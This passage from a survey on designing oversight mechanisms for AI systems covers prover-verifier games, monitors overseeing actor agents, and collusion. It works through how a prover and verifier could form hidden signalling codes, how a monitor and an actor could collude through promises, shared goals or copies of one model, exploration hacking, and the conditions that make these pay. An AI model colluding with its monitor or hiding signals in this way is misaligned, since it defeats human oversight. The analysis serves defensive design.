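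The proof for the two verifier-first orders assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound strategy. If the verifier commits to that strategy, the prover replies with valid proofs and the verifier makes no errors. Any incomplete or unsound strategy leads to some errors when the prover makes its best reply, so a verifier that moves first never chooses one.

When the prover moves first, the failure comes from its loss function, which is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover always sends junk, the verifier can only say 50%, and the prover loses 1 bit per case. Suppose it instead sends a crashing input for half of the programs that crash. The verifier is then certain about those, but it gives only a one-in-three chance of "yes" to junk, and the prover's average loss rises to 1.19 bits. If the prover sends every crashing input it can find, junk proves that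 the answer is "no", and its loss is infinite. It therefore commits to junk. (With a reward simply proportional to the probability of "yes", the prover would be indifferent, because a well-calibrated verifier's probabilities average 50% whatever the prover sends.)

This is the reverse of prover-estimator debate, whose guarantees have the prover commit first.

### A prover that looks one step ahead

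Ordinary training resembles the simultaneous game, which has a useless equilibrium, but it can still reach the good one. Suppose again that the prover sends a crashing input for half of the crashing programs. With the verifier's current behaviour held fixed, replacing junk with a crashing input raises the probability of "yes" from one-third to one, so training makes crashing inputs more common. Once the prover sends them for 90% of crashing programs, junk has only a 9% chance of getting a "yes", which gives the prover a stronger incentive to replace it.

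Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent follows this path in a very small signalling problem if the prover starts with some chance of sending each possible message. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. In a harder task, an untrained prover might almost never find a valid certificate, so the verifier would have nothing to learn from. They therefore recommend training the prover on the task before the game begins.

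They also prove that gradient descent leads to junk if the prover's updates account for how the verifier will respond. Standard training methods don't do this, but a model that knew the verifier was learning from its messages could withhold certificates for the same reason, which would be a form of exploration hacking.

### Several rounds and several provers

In these games, the verifier reads one message and decides. Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, also let the verifier ask questions the prover can't predict. For example, to test whether two networks have the same structure, the verifier can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

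In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extend prover-verifier games to such conversations. They call a proof system valid if its worst error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. Once errors are possible, the equilibria of the single-message game no longer match the good protocols. In their counterexample, a valid system isn't an equilibrium because the prover can raise the chance that the verifier accepts one false claim from 3/8 to 5/8. They argue that an equilibrium can also be invalid, because a verifier that minimises its average loss may do badly on rare cases to get a common one right.

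They restore the match by basing the losses on the worst case instead of the average. The table shows what the equilibria of their three main protocols guarantee. The verifier commits first in each protocol.

| Protocol | Players | What an equilibrium guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| nip | One prover, one verifier | A valid proof system, whatever the prover does |
| mnip | Two provers who can't communicate during questioning | A valid proof system, whatever the provers planned together |
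| zk-nip | One prover, one verifier, and two further players who test for leaks | A valid proof system that reveals as little as possible beyond the answer |

The extra rounds and players also let a fast verifier settle more questions with the help of unlimited provers. One message is enough for problems with short proofs (the class NP). A conversation with one prover covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE). With two provers, the verifier can settle problems whose written proofs would be exponentially long (NEXP), because it can check each prover's answers against the other's.

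The two-prover guarantee is unusual because it holds even if the provers collude beforehand. They may agree on a joint strategy and share a source of random numbers, as two copies of one model could. But the designer has to prevent them from communicating once the questions begin.

Validity is a weak standard, however, because a verifier that accepts every true claim and 90% of false ones meets it. In the classical theory, a verifier can repeat the conversation with new random questions until errors are rare, but a neural network may have to be retrained before it can combine the results properly.

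Hammond and Adam-Day ran two experiments. In the first, small networks decided whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. With the nip protocol, the verifier learned to do this almost perfectly. The other protocols didn't help, partly because the verifier in the single-message protocol can't query the prover about a random point.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The nip and mnip protocols raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts was also lowest with mnip.

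Part of the gain may come from the training method. The verifier trained alone learned to reject too often because its training data included only conversations that ended in a correct verdict. When the experimenters replaced some of its verdicts with the true answer during training, its accuracy rose substantially, even without a prover.

### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a related game to make a model's solutions to school maths problems easier to follow. The same GPT-4-family model played both a helpful prover and a sneaky one, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from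 all the earlier provers, then trained the provers against it.

Training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy, but people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The sneaky prover also needed more and more training to fool each new verifier.

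The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and robustness didn't improve from round to round when the verifier was as large as the prover. Training for legibility also lowered accuracy, with the helpful prover right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

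Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this problem by splitting the prover's job in two. A solver learns to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, while a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. They prove that when the verifier commits first, every equilibrium is complete and sound, and the translator always keeps the solver's answer.

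In Kim and Lee's experiment, also on school maths, the translator was right 56.9% of the time and the solver 57.0%. Their version of the ordinary game achieved only 22.3%, though they note that its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Both proofs assume that the verifier could, in principle, judge solutions perfectly. The theorems therefore don't cover weaker verifiers, the case designers most need to understand.

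### How training approximates committing first

Once the designer freezes and deploys a verifier, the verifier is committed to a strategy, and any prover it meets afterwards moves second. During training, however, the verifier has to learn how provers would respond to a strategy before it settles on one.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier, so that its strategy is always close to the best reply to the verifier's. The verifier's update then includes a correction for how the prover will react. Computing this correction exactly is infeasible for a large prover. An approximation known as LOLA needs less computation but may never converge, and even the exact method finds only a local equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these methods in their experiments, which therefore don't test whether the verifier-first theory works in training.

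Anil and colleagues use simple alternating updates instead. Every verifier-first equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they first train until the players seem to reach a Nash equilibrium. They then freeze the verifier and check whether a better-trained prover can fool it.

The rounds used by Kirchner and colleagues are closer to real commitment, because each verifier stays fixed while the provers train against it. But that verifier was trained on the tricks of earlier provers, and its training can't account for the next ones. How well the prover responds also depends on its training. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, but each attack lasted at most 8,000 training steps. A longer attack or a different method might have succeeded.

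### Private codes

Having the verifier commit first doesn't help if it and the prover are rewarded for the same outcome. Suppose the designer rewards both for correct verdicts on whether programs crash. The prover could write "therefore" in its message when the program crashes and "thus" when it doesn't, and the verifier could read the answer from that word without running anything. Every verdict would be correct, and neither would gain by changing its strategy. A verifier that moved first could still choose this code instead of real checking, and would earn more by doing so if running programs reduced its reward. A person reading the messages would see nothing unusual and would have no evidence for any of the verdicts.

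The code fails as soon as the verifier is paired with a prover that always argues for "yes", because that prover will always write "therefore". Anil and colleagues showed this in two small experiments. In one, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign or a red one, but it could see only parts of the image. They trained some verifiers with a cooperative prover and others with a prover that always argued for "blue". They then froze each verifier and trained a prover to fool it.

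The verifiers from cooperative training accepted every false claim. Those trained with an opposed prover rejected all of them, and still rejected 99% in the image task when the experimenters optimised the messages directly. The tables label these figures "precision", but the text also calls them "specificity", the share of false claims rejected. They must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The opposed prover had learned to send the location of the blue plus, or of the most similar patch if there was none. The image results come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier performed best.

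An opposed prover is therefore one remedy for private codes, but it works only if it finds the code. In the maths experiments, the helpful and sneaky provers at first wrote in such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart. A verifier could then learn to recognise the helpful style instead of checking the maths. Kirchner and colleagues found that the styles converged over the rounds if the reward penalised any solution that was less convincing than average, whichever prover wrote it. The styles stayed distinct under a reward that put correctness or incorrectness first. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) replaces the trained adversary with random noise in the evidence, which is simpler but less likely to reproduce a particular code.

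The reward Kim and Lee use in training may let the translator and verifier develop a private code. In their theorem, the translator's reward always rises as its translation becomes more convincing. In training, however, when the solver is wrong and the translation is already more convincing than average, the translator earns less if it convinces the verifier further. The translator and verifier then both benefit from marking wrong answers, which the translator could do by leaving the error visible or by using a private signal.

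A second remedy is to replace the verifier with a fresh one, which removes whatever the old verifier had learned. The new verifier can learn the code again if it trains on the same prover's messages, so it is safer to use one that has never seen that prover's work. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) describes a related measure by Hu and colleagues (2020), which compares how well agents perform with their training partners and with independently trained agents. A large drop in performance with the independently trained agents suggests a private convention, but a small drop is less informative because two verifiers built from the same base model might pick up the same code.

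The designer can also write the verifier by hand instead of training it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer and has to be sound against every prover. The prover and verifier can't develop a code because the verifier doesn't adapt, but someone has to be able to specify the check in advance. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead trains a verifier for a fixed model. That model can't adapt its messages to a code, although its existing habits may already reveal which answers are wrong.

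These remedies are suited to codes that form because they earn reward. As in debate, they are weaker against models with goals of their own, because the adversarial prover could leave a code intact on purpose. This is especially a concern if one model plays both provers.

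## A monitor and the agent it monitors

A verifier only gives a verdict, but a monitor may also be able to block an agent's actions or set its rewards. In the last worked example of their paper, Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor that can't do a job itself but knows the bias of the strong agent doing it, called the actor. They design a menu of rewards that makes reporting this bias truthfully the monitor's only best choice. The result assumes that the monitor and the actor can't keep promises to each other, which may not be true of AI systems.

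### Approval, permissions or rewards

Suppose the actor controls the cooling in a data centre. The right setting, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the actor sees it. The designer wants the actor to choose θ, but the actor prefers θ + b and the monitor prefers θ + w. Each of the three has a loss equal to the squared distance between the actual setting and the one it prefers.

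The designer decides in advance what kind of rule the monitor can choose. The monitor learns b before anyone knows θ, perhaps by reading the actor's chain of thought, and then chooses a rule. The actor sees both the rule and θ before acting. The table shows the average losses, where d = b − w and e = |d|. The last column gives the monitor's loss, followed by the designer's, for b = 0.3 and w = 0.1.

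| What the monitor can do | Monitor's loss | Designer's loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the actor or impose a setting of 1/2 | The smaller of d² and 1/12 + w² | b² after approval, 1/12 otherwise | 0.040, 0.090 |
| Choose which settings to permit | d² − 4e³/3 | d² − 4e³/3 + 2wd(1 − 2e) + w² | 0.029, 0.063 |
| Choose a reward for each setting | 0 | w² | 0, 0.010 |

The permission formulas apply when e is below 1/2. If the biases are further apart than that, the monitor permits only one setting, w + 1/2, and loses 1/12, while the designer loses 1/12 + w².

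In the example, a monitor that can only approve or reject lets the actor choose the setting it prefers. If the monitor can set permissions, it caps the setting at 0.9, which limits the actor's overshoot when θ is high. If it can set rewards, it deducts 0.4 points per unit of cooling, which moves the actor's setting from θ + 0.3 to θ + 0.1, the setting the monitor prefers.

Each extra power makes the monitor better off, but not always the designer. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1. If the actor is unbiased, approval does the designer no harm, whereas a monitor that sets rewards pulls the actor off target by 0.1. If the actor's bias is instead 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero, then by the formulas, the designer does best with approval when p is below about 9%, permissions when it is between 9% and 12%, and rewards when it is higher. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a designer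 should give the monitor more discretion when the actor is more likely to be biased, and less when the monitor is more biased.

### A menu that makes the monitor truthful

A monitor that can choose any reward corrects the actor only until the actor does what the monitor wants. Bergemann and colleagues therefore restrict its choice. The monitor reports a bias, k, and the report fixes the actor's reward for each setting a:

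r(a) = −2ka, for settings from 0 to 1

r(ā) = (ā − 1)² − 2kā

r(1 − ā) = (ā − 1)² − 2k(1 − ā)

Here ā is an extreme setting well above 1, and 1 − ā is its mirror image below 0. Any other setting carries an unlimited penalty.

When the monitor reports a bias k between 0 and 1, the reward cancels exactly that much of the actor's bias b. The actor then behaves as though its bias were b − k, so it chooses θ if the report is truthful. Without the extreme settings, the monitor would report b − w, which would leave the actor with the monitor's own bias, w.

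The extreme settings deter false reports because a false report can lead the actor to choose one, which the monitor dislikes. The actor gains 2(ā − 1)(θ + b − k − 1) by choosing ā instead of 1. This gain is never positive after a truthful report. If the monitor has understated the bias, the gain is positive whenever θ is above 1 − (b − k), so the actor chooses ā. If the monitor has overstated the bias, the actor chooses 1 − ā when θ is low. The monitor gains little from a small lie because its own bias is small, but it loses a lot whenever the actor chooses an extreme setting.

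If the monitor's bias is at most w̄ in either direction, truth is its only best choice as long as

ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

For a bias of up to 0.1, ā must be above about 1.56. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the menu with ā = 1.8, which by the same formula covers biases up to about 0.178. The designer needs to know only the limit on the monitor's bias, not the actual value of either bias, and she gets her ideal setting for every combination of the two.

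However, the monitor must know the actor's bias very precisely. By the same formulas, if it underestimates the bias by 0.01, the actor goes to the extreme 1% of the time. The designer then loses about 0.007 on average with ā = 1.8, but about 0.16 with ā = 5. Her loss from an actor with a bias of 0.3 and no monitor would be only 0.09, so she can't make the extreme setting as severe as she likes.

### What happens if the actor keeps a promise

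This calculation uses their menu but isn't from their paper. The actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1 and the extreme setting is 1.8. The monitor reports a bias of 0.2, and in return the actor promises never to choose 1.8. The actor then chooses θ + 0.1, capped at 1. The actor's payoff in the table includes its rewards.

| What happens | Monitor's loss | Actor's payoff | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
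| Monitor reports 0.3 | 0.010 | −0.390 | 0 |
| Monitor reports 0.2, actor keeps its promise | 0.0003 | −0.280 | 0.009 |
| Monitor reports 0.2, actor breaks its promise | 0.056 | −0.272 | 0.081 |

If the actor keeps its promise, the monitor and the actor both gain from the agreement and the designer loses. But when θ is above 0.9, the actor does better by choosing 1.8. If it does so whenever it can gain, the monitor's expected loss from the extreme setting is about 0.056, compared with at most 0.01 saved by lying. A monitor that expects this will report truthfully. The monitor will lie only if it thinks the actor is at least 83% likely to keep its promise.

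The designer could try to remove the actor's share of the gain by deducting a fixed amount from its reward whenever the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3. The deduction doesn't affect the actor's choice of setting. It has to be at least 0.110 to make the agreement unattractive to an actor with a bias of 0.3. But if it exceeds 0.090, an actor whose true bias is 0.2 would benefit from a report of 0.3, and a monitor with a bias of −0.1 would be willing to make that report. No fixed deduction therefore prevents both lies, so the designer would need to know the direction of the monitor's bias.

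Removing reports from the menu can also help. If the designer knows that the actor's bias is either 0 or 0.3, she can leave out 0.2. Reporting 0 would then lower the monitor's payoff by 0.031 even if the actor kept its promise, because the actor would overshoot the monitor's favourite by too much. This works only if the possible biases are far apart.

### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time. In 1959, the economist Robert Aumann proposed a much stricter test called strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains.

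Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987, is less demanding. It does not have to withstand joint changes that would fail because some members would gain by betraying the others. The definition is recursive, because a betrayal by several members counts only if it would itself survive betrayal by some of them.

The designs discussed so far show the difference between the two standards. In each row of the table, we assume the players care only about the payoffs in the example.

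| Intended equilibrium | Coalition-proof? | Strong? |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders who earn by agreeing both report honestly | No | No |
| The monitor reports the actor's bias truthfully | Yes | No |
| Two debaters with opposed rewards | Yes | Yes |

The graders can all get higher rewards by switching to constant approval, and they don't have to trust each other to do it. The monitor and actor can also both do better, but only through an agreement that the actor would want to break. No agreement can make both debaters better off.

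*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows how a designer can make agreements unstable by adding actions to a game. The paper uses semi-strong equilibrium, a close relative of coalition-proofness. Under this concept, a joint change of strategy does not rule out an equilibrium if any member of the group would then gain by changing its own strategy.

In their opening example, three pirates share 300 coins. If they all cooperate, each gets 100, but two of them can defect together and take 150 each. The designer adds a "betray" option, which lets a pirate kill a partner who defects and take all 300 coins. If both partners choose to betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets everything. With this option, two pirates can no longer trust each other to split the treasure.

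Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do something similar for any Nash equilibrium if payoffs are bounded. When players have independent private information or none, the intended equilibrium gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium. When their private information is correlated, this holds only for the combined payoff of every group of two or more players.

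If the intended equilibrium involves randomising, the actor can betray a colluding monitor by placing a bet. Suppose the monitor is meant to audit half of all jobs at random but has agreed with the actor to audit only 10%. The designer lets the actor bet that a job will not be audited, winning 0.5 if it is right and losing 0.5 if it is wrong. The bet earns nothing on average against an honest monitor, but 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 against the colluding one. The monitor pays a large fine whenever the actor wins the bet, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile for it.

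This is a useful general method, but it doesn't improve the monitor's menu, whose honest outcome already withstands any agreement that the actor would want to break. It also doesn't stop pirates from taking 150 coins each if they can bind themselves to an agreement. Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff about the new actions because rational players would never use them. That would be risky with trained components, which try actions at random and would soon learn that the promised rewards didn't exist. How much reward the designer must be prepared to provide is an open question.

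### Ways to make a promise credible

**Repetition.** If the monitor and actor work together on many jobs, the monitor can respond to a broken promise by reporting truthfully from then on. In the example, the actor gains at most 0.16 by breaking its promise on one job, while each further job under the agreement is worth about 0.11 more to it than a job with truthful reports. The actor therefore keeps its promise if the chance of another job with the same monitor is always at least 59%.

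The general result is called the folk theorem. When players repeat a game indefinitely, they can sustain in equilibrium almost any jointly possible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. This requires that the players care enough about future payoffs and can observe one another's behaviour well enough to punish a betrayal. A mechanism that has one equilibrium when used once may therefore have many when used repeatedly.

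A known final job can prevent this. The actor would break its promise on the last job, so the monitor would have no reason to lie on that job. The monitor will therefore report truthfully on the last job whatever happens on the one before, and the same reasoning rules out the agreement on every earlier job. More extreme settings also help, because they increase the actor's temptation to break its promise. With ā = 5, the actor keeps its promise only if the chance of another job is at least 88%. However, small errors by the monitor do far more harm in such settings.

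The designer can also train the actor on the reward from each job separately. Training then reinforces choosing 1.8 whenever that earns more reward on the current job, whatever happens on later ones. AISI asks how training agents to be short-sighted in this way would affect the trade-off between safety and usefulness, though its concern is power-seeking. Even after such training, a model that has developed long-term goals of its own may keep its promises.

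**Visible code.** An actor can make its promise credible on a single job by showing the monitor a program that never chooses 1.8. The monitor acts first, so it doesn't have to commit to anything. Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another's code. Two such programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by defecting. For example, each can cooperate only if the other's code is identical to its own.

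AISI notes that subgame-perfect equilibrium, which ruled out bluffs in the worker and checker's game, may be too narrow for agents that can commit like this. The monitor's menu also relies on subgame perfection, because the actor must choose 1.8 whenever that gives it a higher payoff. The monitor may have learned the actor's bias by reading its chain of thought, so the actor could also use its chain of thought to show that it intends to keep its word. This is weaker evidence than code, because a model can write one thing and do another, but the monitor needs to be only 83% sure that the actor will keep its word.

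This gives the designer reason to limit what components can see of each other, but not too much. AISI suggests using open-source game theory, the study of agents that can at least partly read each other's code, to work out how much visibility would encourage cooperation or discourage collusion.

**Copies of one model.** Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that players can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma even if they learn only how similar they are. Two copies of one model may know how similar they are from the start, and may be able to agree without communicating, as with the stock phrases in peer prediction. AISI warns that AI systems that cannot communicate may still coordinate in ways people don't expect, which would make their collusion harder to detect.

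Copies may also share goals, in which case the actor doesn't need to promise anything. Suppose the actor values the monitor's payoff more than a third as much as its own. When θ is 1, choosing 1.8 would raise the actor's own payoff by 0.16 but lower the monitor's by 0.48, and the trade-off is even worse at lower values of θ. The actor therefore never chooses the extreme, and the monitor can safely lie.

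A shared bias causes a simpler problem. If the monitor is a copy of the actor with the same bias of 0.3, it will lie even if it expects the actor to choose 1.8, because reporting 0.2 lowers its expected loss from 0.090 to 0.066. To prevent this, the designer would need an extreme setting above 2.13, and she would have to know that the monitor's bias could be as large as 0.3.

### What economists know about bribed supervisors

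The monitor in the example lies because it benefits directly. A monitor with no interest in the outcome would want something in return for lying, such as help on a later task. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) studied this problem in organisations where a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor may find evidence that the agent could do better, which it can hide but can't invent. Tirole argued that coalitions can considerably reduce both communication within an organisation and supervisors' effort.

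To prevent a bribe, the principal has to reward the monitor for evidence by at least as much as the agent would offer to suppress it. If an agent would lose 10 points when evidence of a shortcut is reported, the monitor's bonus for reporting it must be at least 10. If half the value of any bribe is lost in the exchange, for instance because the favours are worth less to the monitor than what the agent gives up to provide them, 5 points is enough. Making it hard for the monitor and the agent to exchange favours therefore reduces the bonus needed for honest monitoring. The bonus works only if evidence is hard to fake, since a monitor that could forge it would accuse every agent.

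An agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and the cost of supervision to Tirole's model. In this extended model, the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. An AI monitor that can read a whole log at little cost may meet this condition, but one that needs a long investigation may not.

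**Private information as an obstacle.** Colluders have to agree on a price, and each may exaggerate how much it needs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort added this difficulty to the theory in 1997. In their model, the side contract has to give each colluder a reason to reveal private information to the other, just as the principal's contract does. Some agreements that would benefit both colluders may therefore fail.

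*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies whether a principal can create this obstacle on purpose by secretly varying the monitor's incentives. Suppose an actor would lose 10 points if the monitor reported its misconduct. If the actor knows that the monitor's bonus for reporting is 5, it offers a bribe of 5 and the monitor suppresses the evidence. Now suppose the principal draws the bonus at random between 0 and 10 and tells only the monitor. The actor's best offer is still 5, but the monitor refuses it half the time. An actor whose misconduct is discovered by the monitor then loses 7.5 points on average instead of 5, although the average bonus is the same.

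Ortner and Chassang show that random incentives can benefit the principal, depending on what private information the monitor and agent already have. The principal can't observe this information, so the paper provides a way to evaluate such policies using only unverified reports.

A designer who writes a monitor's rewards can easily vary them. The actor can't trust the monitor to report its true bonus, because a monitor seeking a bigger bribe will exaggerate it. This obstacle to bribery disappears if the two share a goal, since neither then has a reason to mislead the other. Varying the rewards would also do little in the data-centre example, where no bribe changes hands.

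Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that a principal can often prevent any loss from collusion, however the colluders bargain. Their approach in effect sells the project to the agents for a fixed price, so the agents bear any loss from manipulation and the principal's payoff stays the same. The result covers a wide range of cases with risk-neutral agents, but it assumes that they start colluding only after accepting the contract. The approach is hard to apply to the cooling example because the designer never sees θ and so can't charge the pair for missing it.

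An agent can also threaten a monitor instead of bribing it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers an agent that can retaliate against a monitor it suspects of reporting it. If the designer intervenes only after a report, any intervention reveals that the monitor made one. The paper finds that a successful policy has to make intervention weaker evidence of a report. For example, a designer could investigate 30% of the jobs a monitor flags and 10% of the rest. If the monitor flags a fifth of all jobs, an agent under investigation can be only about 43% sure that the monitor flagged it. The drawback is that the designer leaves most of the flagged jobs uninvestigated.

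*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) finds that giving the middle layers of an organisation more discretion can sometimes prevent them from colluding with workers below them. This result also depends on private information. But in the cooling example, more discretion lets a biased monitor do more damage, so a designer has to consider which problem is worse.

### Counting the agents who could have prevented harm

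The proposals so far try to make collusion unattractive. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) instead spreads decisions across agents so that a few colluders can't cause harm on their own. The agents act in sequence, and each can see what has happened so far. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided harm whatever the others did. A mechanism has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

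For example, suppose one agent writes a patch and another can reject it. If the writer can always produce a safe patch and the reviewer can always recognise and reject an unsafe one, both are responsible for any unsafe patch that ships, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

Mohsen and Naumov say that (k + 1)-oversight protects against collusion by k agents. If k agents collude and harm results, at least one agent outside the group must have had a strategy to prevent it. The harm can't happen if every agent outside the group uses such a strategy whenever it has one.

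They prove that if a designer can achieve k-oversight by reassigning decisions, she can do so with exactly k agents. They also give an algorithm that finds such an assignment, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of points in the decision process. That number can be huge, since 20 successive yes-or-no decisions lead to about a million possible outcomes.

The model has no payoffs, so it shows which agents could prevent harm but not whether they would want to. For example, the patch writer and reviewer have two-oversight even if both would gain from shipping an unsafe patch. The definition also counts copies of one model as separate agents, although they may all join the same agreement. An arrangement with only k agents is easy to build, but k-oversight fails if all of them collude, because there are no agents outside the group.

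In peer oversight, a monitor that controls permissions can block settings above 1 and so prevent that kind of harm whatever the actor wants, but a monitor that only sets rewards can't stop an actor that ignores them. In Bergemann and colleagues' menu, the designer deliberately leaves the extreme settings available, which is dangerous if those settings could cause serious damage.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

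*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts measures against collusion between firms into five groups and suggests an AI version of each. It also reviews the conditions that make collusion easier, including a small group that interacts repeatedly and can observe its members' behaviour, clear gains for everyone involved, barriers to newcomers, a credible way to punish cheats, and weak outside scrutiny. A monitor and the single actor it is permanently assigned to could easily meet all of these conditions.

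| Measure | Use against cartels | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Rewards for agents that report collusion |
| Monitoring | Audits, statistical tests of bids | Full logs, random audits, overseer agents |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry | One-off interactions, rotating partners, varied models |
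| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate control of oversight, staged deployment, a way to shut the system down |

Sanctions and monitoring work well together in the cooling example. The monitor gains less than 0.01 from the agreement, so if the designer can measure the actor's true bias directly on 1% of jobs, a fine of 1 point for a false report is enough to deter the monitor. If the actor can compensate the monitor, the expected fine has to outweigh their combined gain of about 0.119, which takes a fine of about 12 points. Fines work only if the monitor cares about points and the designer can measure bias in a way the pair can't fool.

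She may also notice a pattern in the settings. Under the agreement, the actor never chooses a setting below 0.1 and chooses exactly 1 on a tenth of jobs. With honest reports, 30 jobs in a row would all have settings of at least 0.1 only about 4% of the time. This test requires her to know how often each value of θ occurs. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to avoid known tests, and that similar training can make agents behave alike without colluding.

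Leniency is harder to transfer. If the designer rewarded the actor for revealing that the monitor's report was too low, the actor would make the same claim about truthful reports. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that false accusations and the difficulty of verifying them are serious problems.

They also describe a proposal for pricing algorithms that protects the first agent to break a cartel if the others punish it. In the cooling example, the monitor punishes the actor simply by reporting truthfully, so protecting the actor would mean compensating it for being monitored honestly. Even an actor with an honest monitor could claim the compensation by choosing 1.8 once.

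Rotating monitors makes an agreement harder to sustain, because an actor that rarely meets the same monitor twice has little to gain by keeping its promise. But if the monitors are all copies of the same model or share records of past behaviour, a new one may continue the old agreement, so the designer also needs the monitors to differ from one another.

A developer can also undermine sanctions by copying an agent or altering it slightly to escape its record. Idowu and colleagues say there is no agreed standard for when a modified model counts as a new one. Several of the measures also conflict with one another. For example, restricting communication makes collusion harder to plan but also harder to report.

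Their paper offers a useful list of options, but most of the evidence it cites comes from human markets or simulated pricing agents. In one simulation, a large enough penalty for charging above the market average almost eliminated collusion. An oversight designer employs a monitor because she can't tell what the right answer is, so she usually has no benchmark like the market average to compare with.

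## Which outcome groups of language models settle on

A mechanism's equilibria are the outcomes at which a group of AI components could stay. Where the components start and how they learn determine which equilibrium, if any, the group reaches. If a good equilibrium is only one of several, training may lead to another, and even a unique equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it.

### Honest graders in a mixed population

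Suppose the designer has many graders instead of two and pairs them at random. Some report what they see, and the rest approve everything. As before, each is right 80% of the time and earns 1 point when its verdict matches its partner's. If a share p of the graders is honest, the average rewards are

honest grader: 0.68p + 0.5(1 − p)

constant approver: 0.5p + (1 − p)

Training reinforces whichever strategy earns more. Honesty earns more only if 0.68p is greater than 0.5, where p is the share of graders who are honest, so it spreads only if more than about 74% of the graders start out honest.

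The decline below that threshold can be slow at first. Suppose 70% of graders start honest, and each strategy's share grows in proportion to its average reward. Honest graders initially earn 0.626 and approvers earn 0.65. After six rounds 61% are still honest, but after 16 rounds only about 4% are. A designer who watched only the early rounds might not notice the decline.

Random errors favor constant approval. If seven of 24 honest graders switched to constant approval by accident, the others would have a reason to follow. Moving the group back would require 17 to become honest at once. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed in 1993 that when errors are rare and independent, a group like this spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes more errors to leave, which here is constant approval.

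Under the multi-task scheme from peer prediction, honest grading no longer needs a minimum starting share to spread against constant approval. Two honest graders earn 0.18 each on average, and any pair that includes a constant approver earns 0, so honesty does better from any starting share. But the threshold returns if the other graders judge by length. Two graders who judge by length earn 0.5 each and a mixed pair earns 0, so honesty spreads only if 0.18p exceeds 0.5(1 − p), where p is the share of honest graders. That again requires more than about 74% of graders to be honest.

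### Mechanisms that learners can reach

Antonio Cabrales and Roberto Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in Adaptive Better-Response Dynamics*, ask what a designer can achieve with players who only adjust step by step. Their players switch to any message that does at least as well as their current one, given what the others are sending. An honest equilibrium is stable under this process only if every departure that changes the outcome makes the player strictly worse off, because otherwise players can drift away without losing anything.

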